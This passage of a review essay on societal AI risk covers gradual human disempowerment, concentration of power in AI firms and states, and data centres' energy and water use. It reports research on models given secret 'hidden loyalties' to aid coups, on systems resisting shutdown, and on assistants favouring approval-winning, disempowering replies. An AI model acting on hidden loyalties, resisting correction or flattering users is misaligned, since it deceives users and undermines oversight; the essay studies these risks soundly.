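| **Taxes on wages** | 60 | 10 |
| **Taxes on spending** | 25 | 20 |
| **Taxes on other companies' profits** | 15 | 10 |
| **Taxes on five AI companies** | 0 | 80 |
| **Total** | 100 | 120 |

The government now collects 20% more revenue, but it has much less to lose by neglecting its workers. Before the change, a month-long general strike would have cost it about 5 billion in wage taxes, or 5% of its annual revenue. Now the same strike would cost it about 0.8 billion, or 0.7%. If bad schools and clinics reduced wages by a fifth, the government would once have lost 12% of its revenue, and would now lose less than 2%. But if one of the AI companies moved abroad, it would lose 16 billion, or 13%.

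A finance minister who once had to worry about workers' health and skills would have to worry more about the five companies. Ministers would still need votes, but voters who lived on public payments would also suffer if a company left, so a party that promised strict regulation might struggle to win. Elections could be fair and still give voters fewer policies to choose from.

How far this goes depends partly on whether the companies can leave. An oil company can't move its oilfield, but an AI company might be able to serve the same customers from another country. A government would be in a stronger position if it taxed AI where customers used it, rather than taxing profits where companies reported them.

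The nearest real cases are rentier states, which are funded mainly by income such as oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues note that people who pay little tax tend to engage less in politics, while the government can use its wealth to keep elites and the army loyal. *Position* (2026), which proposes a "token tax" on AI, makes the same comparison and describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. That is hardly true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, where oil pays for extensive public services. Both are better examples of relative disempowerment, because their governments provide for citizens who have little say in how they are governed.

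Norway is a counterexample. It was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. But Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so their experience suggests only that strong institutions can withstand a large income from a few companies. It doesn't show whether those institutions would last if the state no longer needed its people's work.

A token tax has a similar limitation. It could fund support for people who lose their jobs, but it would also make the government more dependent on AI companies' success.

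### Kasirzadeh's accumulating disruptions

In the tax example, people lose influence without any disaster, but *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a gradual process that ends in one. Under its "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until it can't recover from a shock it might once have survived. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with the "decisive" catastrophe described in much of the earlier writing, in which a superintelligent system suddenly destroys or overpowers humanity.

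Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake material has made public debate almost impossible, and criminals have taken over household devices. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, and people don't trust official information. Governments busy with crises at home fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

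Unlike the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, this one involves many adversaries, and better cybersecurity might prevent the final attack. But a cybersecurity agency would assess the power grid while a labour ministry counted lost jobs, and neither would measure how much unemployment and distrust had weakened society's ability to recover from a blackout. Kasirzadeh calls this the "risk fragmentation problem". She proposes that bodies overseeing different sectors share data on how risks combine, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system.

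Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread fast, but the world economy recovered from it, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent. Her scenario is a thought experiment and includes no estimate of how likely such a collapse is.

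### Votes, property and good advice

People who keep their votes and property may still be unable to protect themselves. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to survive, but think politicians may come to rely on AI to recommend laws, draft them and explain existing ones. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar outcome, in which people keep formal authority but automated processes hold the actual power, because institutions have treated human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and removed it. These accounts show how votes could lose their force, but not that they would. Voters could also act early, for instance by requiring human judges while enough people are still trained to do the job.

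Property could protect people if they owned shares in the companies that grew. Kulveit and colleagues cite a reply by Millidge, who points out that the English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But an aristocrat who sold some land and bought railway shares might have kept up. Pension funds could do something similar for ordinary people by investing in AI companies. People with large pensions would benefit more than people with none, and all shareholders would still depend on courts and police to enforce their rights.

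Another hope is that well-aligned assistants would warn people who were giving up too much control. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this. It searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements or lead to actions that conflicted with the user's values. Severe cases of the most common type, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

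However, when users rated conversations, they gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for such harm. Some people later regretted sending personal messages that Claude had written. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores possible responses during training. Although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, it sometimes gave the more disempowering response a higher score. Assistants trained to earn immediate approval may therefore fail to give unwelcome warnings.

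Moderate and severe cases became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kind of user who sends feedback may have changed. The study mostly measured the potential for harm, and it concerned individuals. A person can take good or bad advice from a chatbot whether or not her government still needs her.

Even a perfect warning about gradual disempowerment might change little, because a manager who learns that automation weakens workers' influence still has competitors who will automate. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests. These might do more than warnings if they helped people act together.

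Earlier machines always left people with other work to do. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may not, because it may increasingly know which task to do as well as how to do it. A person using a calculator still has to know which sum to do.

The employment evidence so far shows limited effects, mostly on young workers, and can't tell us what would happen if AI could do nearly everything. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages would therefore not refute their argument, which also makes the argument hard to test before the damage occurs.

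### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh describe only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the people who would organise to resist it. As examples of such resistance, he cites the English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811–12, the farm workers who did the same in the 1830s and the American screenwriters who demanded rules on AI in 2023. He expects conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or autonomy to it.

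Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because countries have different institutions. The European Union may cushion job losses better than the United States, while China's government can control deployment more tightly. He uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which people react to their expectations of advanced AI strongly enough to redirect its development, so predicting disempowerment could help to prevent it.

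This criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss whether people would notice the process and propose ways to stop it. They think countries that hold back may lose out to those that don't, and that AI surveillance could stop protests before they grow. But they give little evidence that resistance would fail, and Jedlička is right that their scenario depends on resistance failing.

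Jedlička's examples don't show that resistance would succeed. He acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. Resistance therefore has its best chance before AI can replace the people who resist and the soldiers and police who might side with them. He also concedes that some paths could end in disempowerment and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. His critique makes a smooth, worldwide slide into disempowerment less plausible, but it doesn't refute the underlying mechanism.

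### The premise that carries the most weight

If AI never replaces most human work, the argument fails at its third claim. But many optimists also expect AI to do nearly all work, and think people will live well on the proceeds. They disagree with Kulveit and colleagues about the second claim, that institutions serve people largely because the institutions need them. The argument depends most on this claim, because if votes, laws and ordinary decency were enough to keep institutions serving people, a fully automated society could remain democratic.

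Pensioners are a difficult case for the claim. Democracies spend heavily on people who have stopped working, partly because those people vote and partly because everyone else has parents and expects to grow old. A defender could answer that pensioners live among workers whose cooperation the government still needs. Nobody has seen a state that needed none of its people, and even oil-rich governments employ human soldiers and officials. The evidence supports the more modest claim that governments tend to give citizens less say when they depend on them less, unless strong institutions already protect those citizens.

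*Memetic Capture* (2026) instead gives culture the central role, because culture gives people the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It argues that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but the work it cites for this dates from 2014, too early to have measured much of either effect. Culture could well decide whether people object to losing influence, but in the tax example, voters with sensible values would still have little bargaining power.

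### What an early warning would look like

Several papers from 2026 try to define disempowerment precisely enough to measure. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) does so for one person with an AI adviser. Its index is *D* = *V*(alone) − E[*V*(advised)], where *V* is how well the person can achieve the goals she started with and E is the average over possible outcomes.

Suppose an accountant would score 70 without an adviser. If she scores 80 in her first year with one, *D* is −10 and the advice has helped her. If she later relies on it so heavily that she can reach only 60, *D* is +10 and she has lost power, even though her goals are the same. The model doesn't cover advisers that change a person's goals. It also requires estimating how she would have done alone, a difficulty it shares with Galtung's definition of violence.

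Measures for whole societies are less developed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds that gradual disempowerment still needs a clear formal definition, even within the armed forces. It warns that small losses of control might go unnoticed until people have given up their authority, and suggests tracking these losses over time.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that permanent disempowerment requires both a loss of influence and the permanent loss of any realistic way to restore it. Relying on AI doesn't necessarily lead to either.

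Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP, the money AI systems spend without supervision, the share of major company decisions they make and the complexity of new laws. Most of these indicators track how much AI does. Early-warning indicators should also track whether people can still overrule AI, since this ability could decline even while services improve. A government could record how often appeals against automated decisions succeed, what share of its revenue comes from its five largest taxpayers, and whether an office could do its job for a month without AI. One bad result would mean little, but if several of these measures worsened together for years, that would be a reason to intervene.

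These measures would not provide a probability of disempowerment, and current estimates are matters of judgement. Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about a wider set of risks over a five-year horizon. On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophic results from inequality and unemployment above 10%, even with practical countermeasures. But a financial loss of more than $100 billion could count as catastrophic, which is a far lower threshold than permanent disempowerment.

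### Control that people give up by choice

Safety researchers usually picture loss of control as an event in which a system resists correction, perhaps by copying itself to another computer or preventing its operators from shutting it down. They can test for this by giving a model the opportunity and watching what it does. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks and notes that leading developers' tests of dangerous abilities typically cover the sudden kind.

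In a gradual loss, there might be nothing for such tests to detect. For example, a tax office might let a model draft its assessments while officials check each one. After three years of good results, the officials check only a sample. When they retire, the office doesn't replace them, and by the tenth year the model also handles most appeals. Costs and errors have fallen at every step, and a minister has approved each step.

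The model would still shut down if the minister told it to, so it would pass a test of whether it accepts correction. A security audit would find no intruder. But the minister can't realistically give the order, because nobody left in the office knows how to assess a tax return and the government would soon run out of money.

To keep the option of switching the model off, the tax office would have to go on training and paying people to do work that the model does better. Their salaries would appear in every budget, but the government would see the benefit only if it one day needed to use that option.

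## Concentration of power

In gradual disempowerment, people as a whole lose influence to AI, but when power concentrates, some people gain it. For example, when a tax office can no longer work without its AI model, the company that supplies the model gains influence over the government. If someone uses AI to seize power, that is a security problem because there is an adversary. But the costs and rewards of building AI might also leave a few companies in control without anyone planning it, and that outcome fits neither framing.

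### Seizing power with AI

A coup usually needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this obstacle. They point to three sources of risk:

- Loyalty to one person. If AI systems take over the work of soldiers and officials, a leader could insist on systems that follow his orders even when the orders are illegal.
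- Hidden loyalties. Someone involved in building a system could make it serve him secretly while it appears to serve its users. If that system later helps to build its successors, they might inherit the loyalty.
- Exclusive access. A small group that alone could use the most capable models would have something like a large expert staff, and outsiders might not know about it.

These dangers can add to each other. For example, a group with exclusive access would have fewer outsiders checking its systems for hidden loyalties. This is a forecast about systems that could replace soldiers and officials, and nobody has yet carried out such a coup.

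The security framing fits, but the adversary may be a company's chief executive or a head of government. Most security measures protect those people from outsiders. Restricting access to a model does not stop misuse by someone who is authorized to use it, and may keep out people who could have noticed the misuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend measures that also constrain insiders. They say that models should refuse to help anyone seize power, independent experts should look for hidden loyalties, and several institutions should share access to the most capable systems.

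### How a few companies could end up in control

The second route begins with the cost of building an advanced model. A developer must pay for chips, data centres, electricity and researchers before the model earns anything, but serving one more customer costs comparatively little. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to develop and $20 per customer to run for a year. With 100 million customers, the average cost is $40 per customer. A competitor with an equally good model but only 10 million customers would average $220, so it would struggle to match the larger company's price.

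Data and talent can add to this advantage. Customers' requests and corrections can help a developer improve its next model, so the company with the most customers may improve its models fastest. Skilled researchers are scarce, and a large company can offer them more computing power and higher pay. It can also use their work in several products, such as a search engine and office software. *Concentrating intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025) finds that these economies of scale and scope may push the market for the most advanced models towards concentration, even though the leading companies now compete fiercely.

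*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a loop in which computing power leads to better models, better models attract customers, and customers' money pays for more computing power. Whether the leader's advantage grows depends on how strongly each step affects the next. Suppose two companies have 60% and 40% of the market and spend their revenue on new models. Let *r* be the leader's revenue divided by its competitor's, and let next year's ratio be *r*^*k*, where *k* measures how much the leader gains from spending more. The ratio grows if *k* is above 1 and shrinks toward equality if *k* is between 0 and 1.

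| | Leader's share now | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong feedback (*k* = 2)** | 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% |
| **Weak feedback (*k* = 0.5)** | 60% | 55% | 53% | 51% |

Strong feedback "tips" the market towards one company, a risk that Korinek and Vipra examine, while weak feedback lets the competitor catch up. The feedback strength, *k*, is likely to be low if competitors can copy the leader's methods cheaply and customers can switch easily. It could rise if AI does more of the research, because the company with the best model would then have the best help in building the next one.

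A company can also gain power by owning several stages of production, which economists call vertical integration. For example, a cloud company that makes its own model might charge a competitor more for computing power than it charges its own model's team. In *AI monopolies* (Economic Policy), Korinek and Vipra expect AI developers to have increasingly strong reasons to combine with suppliers of chips and data, and with companies that sell to consumers.

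AI companies can gain power over society without seeking it. A company that reserves chips years in advance because it needs them leaves fewer for its competitors. University researchers may also be unable to test the company's claims about its models because they can't afford to run experiments on the same scale.

Power that becomes concentrated without anyone planning it could still be easier to abuse deliberately. One expert surveyed by Saeri and colleagues imagined the three largest AI companies accumulating a critical mass of data and selling it to a government, which then used it for surveillance.

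### Is the market concentrated?

Spending by the largest technology companies has grown. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) reports that the five largest American ones spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and forecasts $660 billion for 2026. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that four companies alone planned to spend about $725 billion that year. Capital investment also includes things other than AI.

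Market shares are harder to pin down. Economists often use the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of companies' percentage shares. Two companies with half the market each give an index of 5,000 (50² + 50²), and a monopoly gives 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same result. American competition agencies consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for different parts of the AI supply chain:

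| | Index | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|
| **Use of the most advanced models** | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| **Cloud computing** | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| **High-bandwidth memory for AI chips** | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| **Advanced chip packaging** | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| **Machines that print the most advanced chips** | 10,000 | 1.0 |

On these figures, public debate about AI companies focuses on the least concentrated part of the supply chain. Akimitsu argues that suppliers further up have power mainly because they could withhold what they sell. A higher price for one component would add little to the cost of the finished product, but developers can't build the product without that component.

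Akimitsu's index of 1,410 for the cloud market is uncertain. The OECD cites an estimate that the three largest cloud companies had 74% of the world market in 2023, which implies an index of at least 1,825 (74²/3), just over the American threshold. The two figures must be based on different dates or different market definitions. The OECD also cites an estimate that Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing, but this too dates from 2023.

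The index also does not account for companies that operate at several stages. Suppose the markets for cloud computing, AI models and office software each have five companies with 20% shares. The index is 2,000 in all three markets, whether there are fifteen separate companies or the same five each time. But the same five would have far more power than fifteen separate companies over a small competitor that needed all three products.

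The evidence of competition between model developers is fairly strong. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Over the same period, prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80%. The number of developers offering the best available performance at some price rose from two to eight in three years, and a model typically remains the best at its price for only a few months. Open models, which anyone can download, have also put pressure on prices. By most estimates, the best of them are months rather than years behind the best closed models, though the gap depends on the test.

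These findings suggest that no single company yet controls the most advanced models, and that *k* has been fairly low so far. But competing developers depend on the same few suppliers of chips and computing power. Nearly all the leading models also come from the United States or China, so a country without its own developers could lose access to them if either government restricted exports.

Price competition also does not guarantee that political power is widely shared. Eight companies that undercut each other could still lobby together against a tax that would affect them all. The price per unit of text processed has fallen, but AI agents use far more units per task. The OECD warns that the effective cost of using AI could therefore rise, especially for large-scale users.

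### The intelligence curse

The worry about a few powerful companies becomes more serious if rulers also stop needing workers. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) shares Kulveit and colleagues' view that institutions serve people largely because they need them. If AI did nearly all work, governments would have less reason to pay for schools and companies less reason to pay good salaries.

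The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse for their citizens than countries with more varied economies. Drago and Laine expect the AI version to be stronger, because oil states still need some human workers. They suggest watching where governments get their money as a sign of the curse. Taxes on companies provided 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

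Research on resource-rich countries supports part of this argument but also shows how much rulers can differ. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Eibl and Hertog. The two countries had similar resource income per person, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, which gives some rulers a reason to share their wealth.

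Oman's example is only partly reassuring. Its ruler did not need his people's taxes, but on this explanation he still needed to prevent a revolt. Drago and Laine think AI surveillance and autonomous drones could remove the threat of revolt. A ruler who provides welfare to avoid one could then withdraw it.

Democratic institutions may offer better protection. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries that were already relatively democratic did not. One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and the Congo, which the essays contrast, differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show that good institutions were the cause. The same reader found it implausible that AI would become able to do every job and then stop improving, with a handful of owners still safely in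 control.

AI is also a less secure source of income than oil. An oilfield keeps much of its value when someone finds another one, but a model can lose most of its value when a competitor releases a better or cheaper one. If prices keep falling as they have since 2024, model developers may never earn the profits that oil companies do. Lower profits would weaken the developers' influence over governments but would not restore workers' bargaining power, since cheap AI could still replace them. Governments could still collect money from whoever owned the chips, land and power stations.

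### Remedies that pull against each other

Measures against theft and misuse can concentrate power. A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers it learns during training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission. Developers can guard the weights, refuse to publish them, or limit who may use the most capable models. Governments could go further and merge several companies' work into one closely guarded project.

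The case for these measures is strongest when a mistake would be permanent. A developer can't recall a published or stolen model, and a single criminal group or hostile state could do serious damage with it. Having several projects also gives thieves more chances. If each of five companies has a 5% chance of losing a comparable model to thieves in a year, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 23%. A single project would be safer as long as its own risk stayed below 23%.

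Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the most extreme version of this idea. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most or all of the mental work people do.) One project would end the race between Western companies and could use the government's best security. But it would be a more valuable target, so it might attract earlier and more serious attacks, and China might speed up its own work in response. Regulation could reduce the dangers of a race between companies, and competition sometimes improves safety because companies examine each other's systems and try to look more responsible than their competitors.

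The effect of a single Western project on power is clearer. No other Western project would have the expertise and the motive to expose its wrongdoing, such as a hidden loyalty in its models. No competitor would force it to sell its best systems to the public, and it would probably work more closely with the government than any of several competing companies would. The law could require it to let other companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, or could ban it from political lobbying. But these rules would be a less dependable check than competition, because the government could repeal them.

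Forethought concludes, with great uncertainty, that a single project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. This conclusion depends on several effects that nobody can measure yet. Even *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided post about the dangers of a single project, concedes that coordinating on high safety standards may be harder with many developers.

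Open release lets new companies build on a model without paying for its development, and it lets researchers inspect the model. A government that runs its own copy doesn't have to worry that a foreign supplier will cut it off. But criminals get the same benefits, and they can remove the model's guardrails.

Publishing a model disperses less power than it might seem to, because users still need chips to run it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which used downloads as the best available measure of adoption, found a fast-growing group of organisations that adapt and repackage models made by others. This gives more people a role, but many of them depend on the original developers to keep publishing. According to the OECD, open models can also create ecosystems that favour the companies that established them.

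Governments can avoid part of the conflict by separating the question of who holds a model from the question of who can use it. A company can keep its weights secure and still sell access to every customer on the same terms. Governments can require strict security from several companies instead of merging them. A parliament and the courts could also have access to the same models as the executive, so that no branch had abilities the others couldn't check.

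Restricting access to an AI ability that is too dangerous to sell widely can also concentrate power. If a model can find serious flaws in the software that other companies use, its developer may want trusted firms to repair their systems before criminals get a similar model. Suppose the developer gives access to twenty large companies. They become safer, while their smaller competitors stay exposed and may lose customers who want better protection. The OECD warns that such selective access can favour large companies in cloud computing, cybersecurity and finance. The developer could publish its reasons for choosing those twenty and set a date for giving others access, but until then it would still decide which of its customers' competitors had to wait.

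## The environmental footprint, between sustainability and energy security

AI companies compete with households, farms and factories for electricity, water and land, even when their models work perfectly and nobody has attacked them. Some governments treat this as a sustainability problem and try to limit what data centres use. Others treat it as an energy security problem and try to supply enough power for data centres without causing blackouts. "Security" here means a reliable supply, so a threat to it needn't involve an adversary.

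### What counts as the footprint

Most estimates start with electricity. Carbon emissions are the electricity used multiplied by the grid's carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide released per kilowatt-hour (kWh). A data centre that uses 100 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year emits 50,000 tonnes on a grid that releases 500 grams per kWh, but 5,000 tonnes on one that releases 50. A fuller estimate adds the water that evaporates in cooling, the materials used and emissions produced in making chips and servers, and the land under buildings and power lines.

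Companies can calculate the emissions from their electricity using either of two carbon intensities. Location-based accounting uses the intensity of the local grid, while market-based accounting gives a company credit for the clean power it buys, even from elsewhere. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives Google's figures for 2024 as 345 grams per kWh by location and 94 by market. The market-based method, which Google prefers, therefore makes the same electricity look nearly four times cleaner.

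Where water is used matters as much as how much is used, since a litre lost in a drought does more damage than one lost in a wet region. Google plans to use air cooling at new sites in water-stressed areas. But it often cools with water because that takes less electricity, so saving water can mean using more electricity.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), whose figures are widely used, estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. It expects them to use about 950 TWh in 2030, close to its earlier projection of 945 TWh, reported in The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). Their share of the world's electricity use would rise from 1.5% in 2025 to about 3% in 2030. Their emissions would double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about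 2% of power-sector emissions.

AI's share of this is less clear. The IEA reports that electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025 and expects it to triple by 2030. All data centres used about 70 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024. If the ordinary ones didn't reduce their use, the AI-focused ones added no more than that. Given their 50% growth, they therefore used at most about 210 TWh in 2025, or 43% of the total. Their share could be much lower, but this calculation leaves out AI that runs in ordinary data centres.

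### From one prompt to a billion

Elsworth and colleagues at Google found that the median text prompt to the company's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025. That is less than a television uses in nine seconds. The table multiplies their figures by a billion prompts a day, an invented but plausible number.

| | One prompt | A billion a day for a year |
|---|---|---|
| **Electricity** | 0.24 Wh | 88 GWh |
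| **Carbon from electricity, market-based** | 0.023 g | about 8,000 tonnes |
| **Carbon from electricity, location-based** | 0.083 g | about 30,000 tonnes |
| **Carbon from hardware** | 0.010 g | about 4,000 tonnes |
| **Water** | 0.26 mL | 95 million litres |

The 88 GWh is about one part in 5,500 of the electricity the world's data centres used in 2025. Much of the gap comes from work unrelated to AI, such as email, films and bank payments. But the prompt figure also omits a lot of AI's own use, including training, data storage, outside networks, users' devices and anything other than text. The water figure covers data centres but not the power stations that supply them.

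Google's figure includes idle machines kept ready for busy periods, and overheads such as cooling. Counting only the AI chips at Google's most efficient sites would give 0.10 Wh, so two companies could publish very different figures for similar products. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT prompt in 2025 but did not explain what it covered.

Multiplying a median by the number of prompts also underestimates the total if a few prompts use far more energy than the rest. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few heavy prompts would distort an average. The IEA says that video generation, reasoning and agent tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. If just 1% of the billion daily prompts were agent tasks that used 1,000 times as much, annual electricity use would rise from 88 GWh to about 960 GWh, while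 the median would stay at 0.24 Wh per prompt.

### When efficiency raises the total

Google reduced the energy used by its median prompt 33-fold in a year, mainly by improving its models. The IEA reports that energy per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. Total energy use still rises if demand grows faster than efficiency. For example, if energy per prompt fell 33-fold and the number of prompts rose 50-fold, total use would rise by about half.

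Efficiency can itself cause some of that growth, because it makes AI cheaper and people then use more of it, which economists call a rebound effect. The formula for accountants' jobs applies here too, with electricity in place of labour. If prices fell in line with efficiency, a tenfold improvement would raise electricity use by 58% if the elasticity of demand were 1.2, and reduce it by 37% if it were 0.8. Electricity is only part of the cost of a prompt, but a better-designed model also needs fewer chips, so its other costs fall as well.

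The growth in data centres' electricity use doesn't prove a large rebound. According to the IEA, major AI companies reported that their active users tripled and their revenue grew fivefold in a year, but some of those customers would have come even without efficiency gains, because the models had improved. To measure the rebound, researchers would have to estimate how much people would have used AI if it had not become more efficient.

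Efficiency rules may fail to limit the footprint, even when companies obey them. Many use power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computers. Google's data centers average 1.09, so perfect cooling and power supplies would save only about 8% of their electricity. PUE also doesn't measure how much computing a site does. A cap or tax on total emissions would apply however many prompts people sent.

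### Disclosure in Europe, faster permits in America

The European Union has leaned towards the sustainability framing, starting with disclosure. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy and water use each year. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption and give this information to regulators on request, but exempts some open models.

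Neither duty limits how much electricity anyone may use. Even together, they don't show how much electricity AI uses at a particular site, because site totals don't separate out AI and model figures omit location. Hacker and colleagues argue that environmental harm also counts as a systemic risk under the AI Act, which would require the largest developers to reduce it.

The US federal government has put supply first. President Trump's *Executive Order 14318* (2025) describes data centres and the power lines that serve them as essential to national security, prosperity and scientific leadership. It offers loans, grants and tax incentives to large projects, including data centres that need more than 100 megawatts. The order also speeds up environmental reviews and revokes an order on AI infrastructure from six months earlier, as the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Accelerating Federal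 Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) explains. In June 2026, federal regulators agreed to let large electricity users connect to the grid more quickly, according to the Associated Press' *Federal regulators back Trump's plan to speed power* (2026).

Congress then passed a law to speed up building while giving other electricity customers some protection. Associated Press' *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* reports that the law shortens the time for challenging projects on environmental grounds, limits who can sue and makes it harder for courts to block construction. New data centres must plan to pay for the extra demand they create or build their own power supply.

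Both framings appeared in the debate. Trump urged the Senate to pass the bill, warning that China would take any data centre Americans didn't want. In The Standard's *US Congress gets first post-'Blue Wave' crack at data centers*, the environmentalist Bill McKibben called it ironic that Congress might make data centres easier to build just after an election largely defined by opposition to them. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat who helped write the bill, defended it as a way to deliver on promises about affordability and accountability.

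Some measures make sense under both framings. A new nuclear plant can add to supply while emitting little carbon, and a data centre that uses less power at busy times strains the grid less and may avoid the need for another power station. The framings conflict most over gas plants and environmental reviews. A gas plant makes supply more secure but raises emissions, while a review may protect a river and delay the power line that would cross it.

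### The Texas pause

Worries about supply can also slow data centres down, as they did in Texas. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to stop connecting new data centres to the state's grid until they had audited them. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026) reports that large users had asked for 474 gigawatts (GW), more than five times the state's record demand, and that data centres accounted for about 90% of this. In his letter, Abbott listed reliable electricity, affordable energy and water among his priorities, and the audit covered water recycling and noise as well as power.

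Much of that demand may never exist. If all the data centres in the queue were built and ran constantly, they would use about 3,700 TWh a year, nearly four times what the IEA expects data centres worldwide to use in 2030. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) quotes the chair of the state's utility commission as saying that much of the load will not come. A 2025 state law makes applicants disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas.

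The pause had large gaps. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that about 300 large projects could face delays, out of more than 1,800 in the queue. Jacobs explains in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that data centres that supplied all their own power were exempt. The exemption makes sense for managing the grid, because a campus with its own gas turbines doesn't take power from other users, but the campus still emits carbon and pollutes the local air. The IEA estimates that such a site would have to build 30–70% more generating capacity than its demand to provide backup. It expects on-site gas to provide 15–27 GW for data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

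Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits in September. According to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, campaigners then found that the state was still approving some construction permits. The state's environmental agency resumed normal reviews in November, before the grid operator published its findings. By then, Abbott had lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals on hold until the legislature passed new laws.

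The pause did get companies to answer questions. Only 28 of 377 (7%) had responded to an earlier state survey on power and water. In the audit, where projects that didn't answer could lose their connection, the response rate was 95%. The two surveys differed in other ways, but the threat probably explains most of the increase.

Getting companies to make their answers public was harder. The grid operator, ERCOT, asked more than 400 projects to let it publish their individual answers. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that only six had agreed by 3 December. ERCOT dropped its request to publish exact locations, hoping more would agree, but kept disclosure optional. If the answers stay confidential, a family that shares a well with a data centre can't use them to find out how much water the centre takes, even though a regulator can use them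 to plan the grid.

### Bills, water and neighbours

Data centres can raise or lower other people's electricity bills. The IEA explains that in a system with spare capacity, a large, steady customer helps pay for plants and lines that already exist, so prices can fall. Where supply is tight, the same customer triggers new investment, and prices can rise. Data centres make a rise more likely because they grow faster than grids and nobody is sure how much power they will use.

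Suppose a town's power system costs $100 million a year and its customers use 1,000 GWh, so they pay 10 cents per kWh. A data centre then arrives, uses another 500 GWh, and pays the same rate as everyone else. That rate depends on how much it costs to upgrade the system for the data centre and on whether the data centre stays.

| | Upgrades cost $20 million a year | Upgrades cost $80 million a year |
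|---|---|---|
| **The data centre stays** | 8 cents | 12 cents |
| **The data centre leaves, and the upgrades still have to be paid for** | 12 cents | 18 cents |

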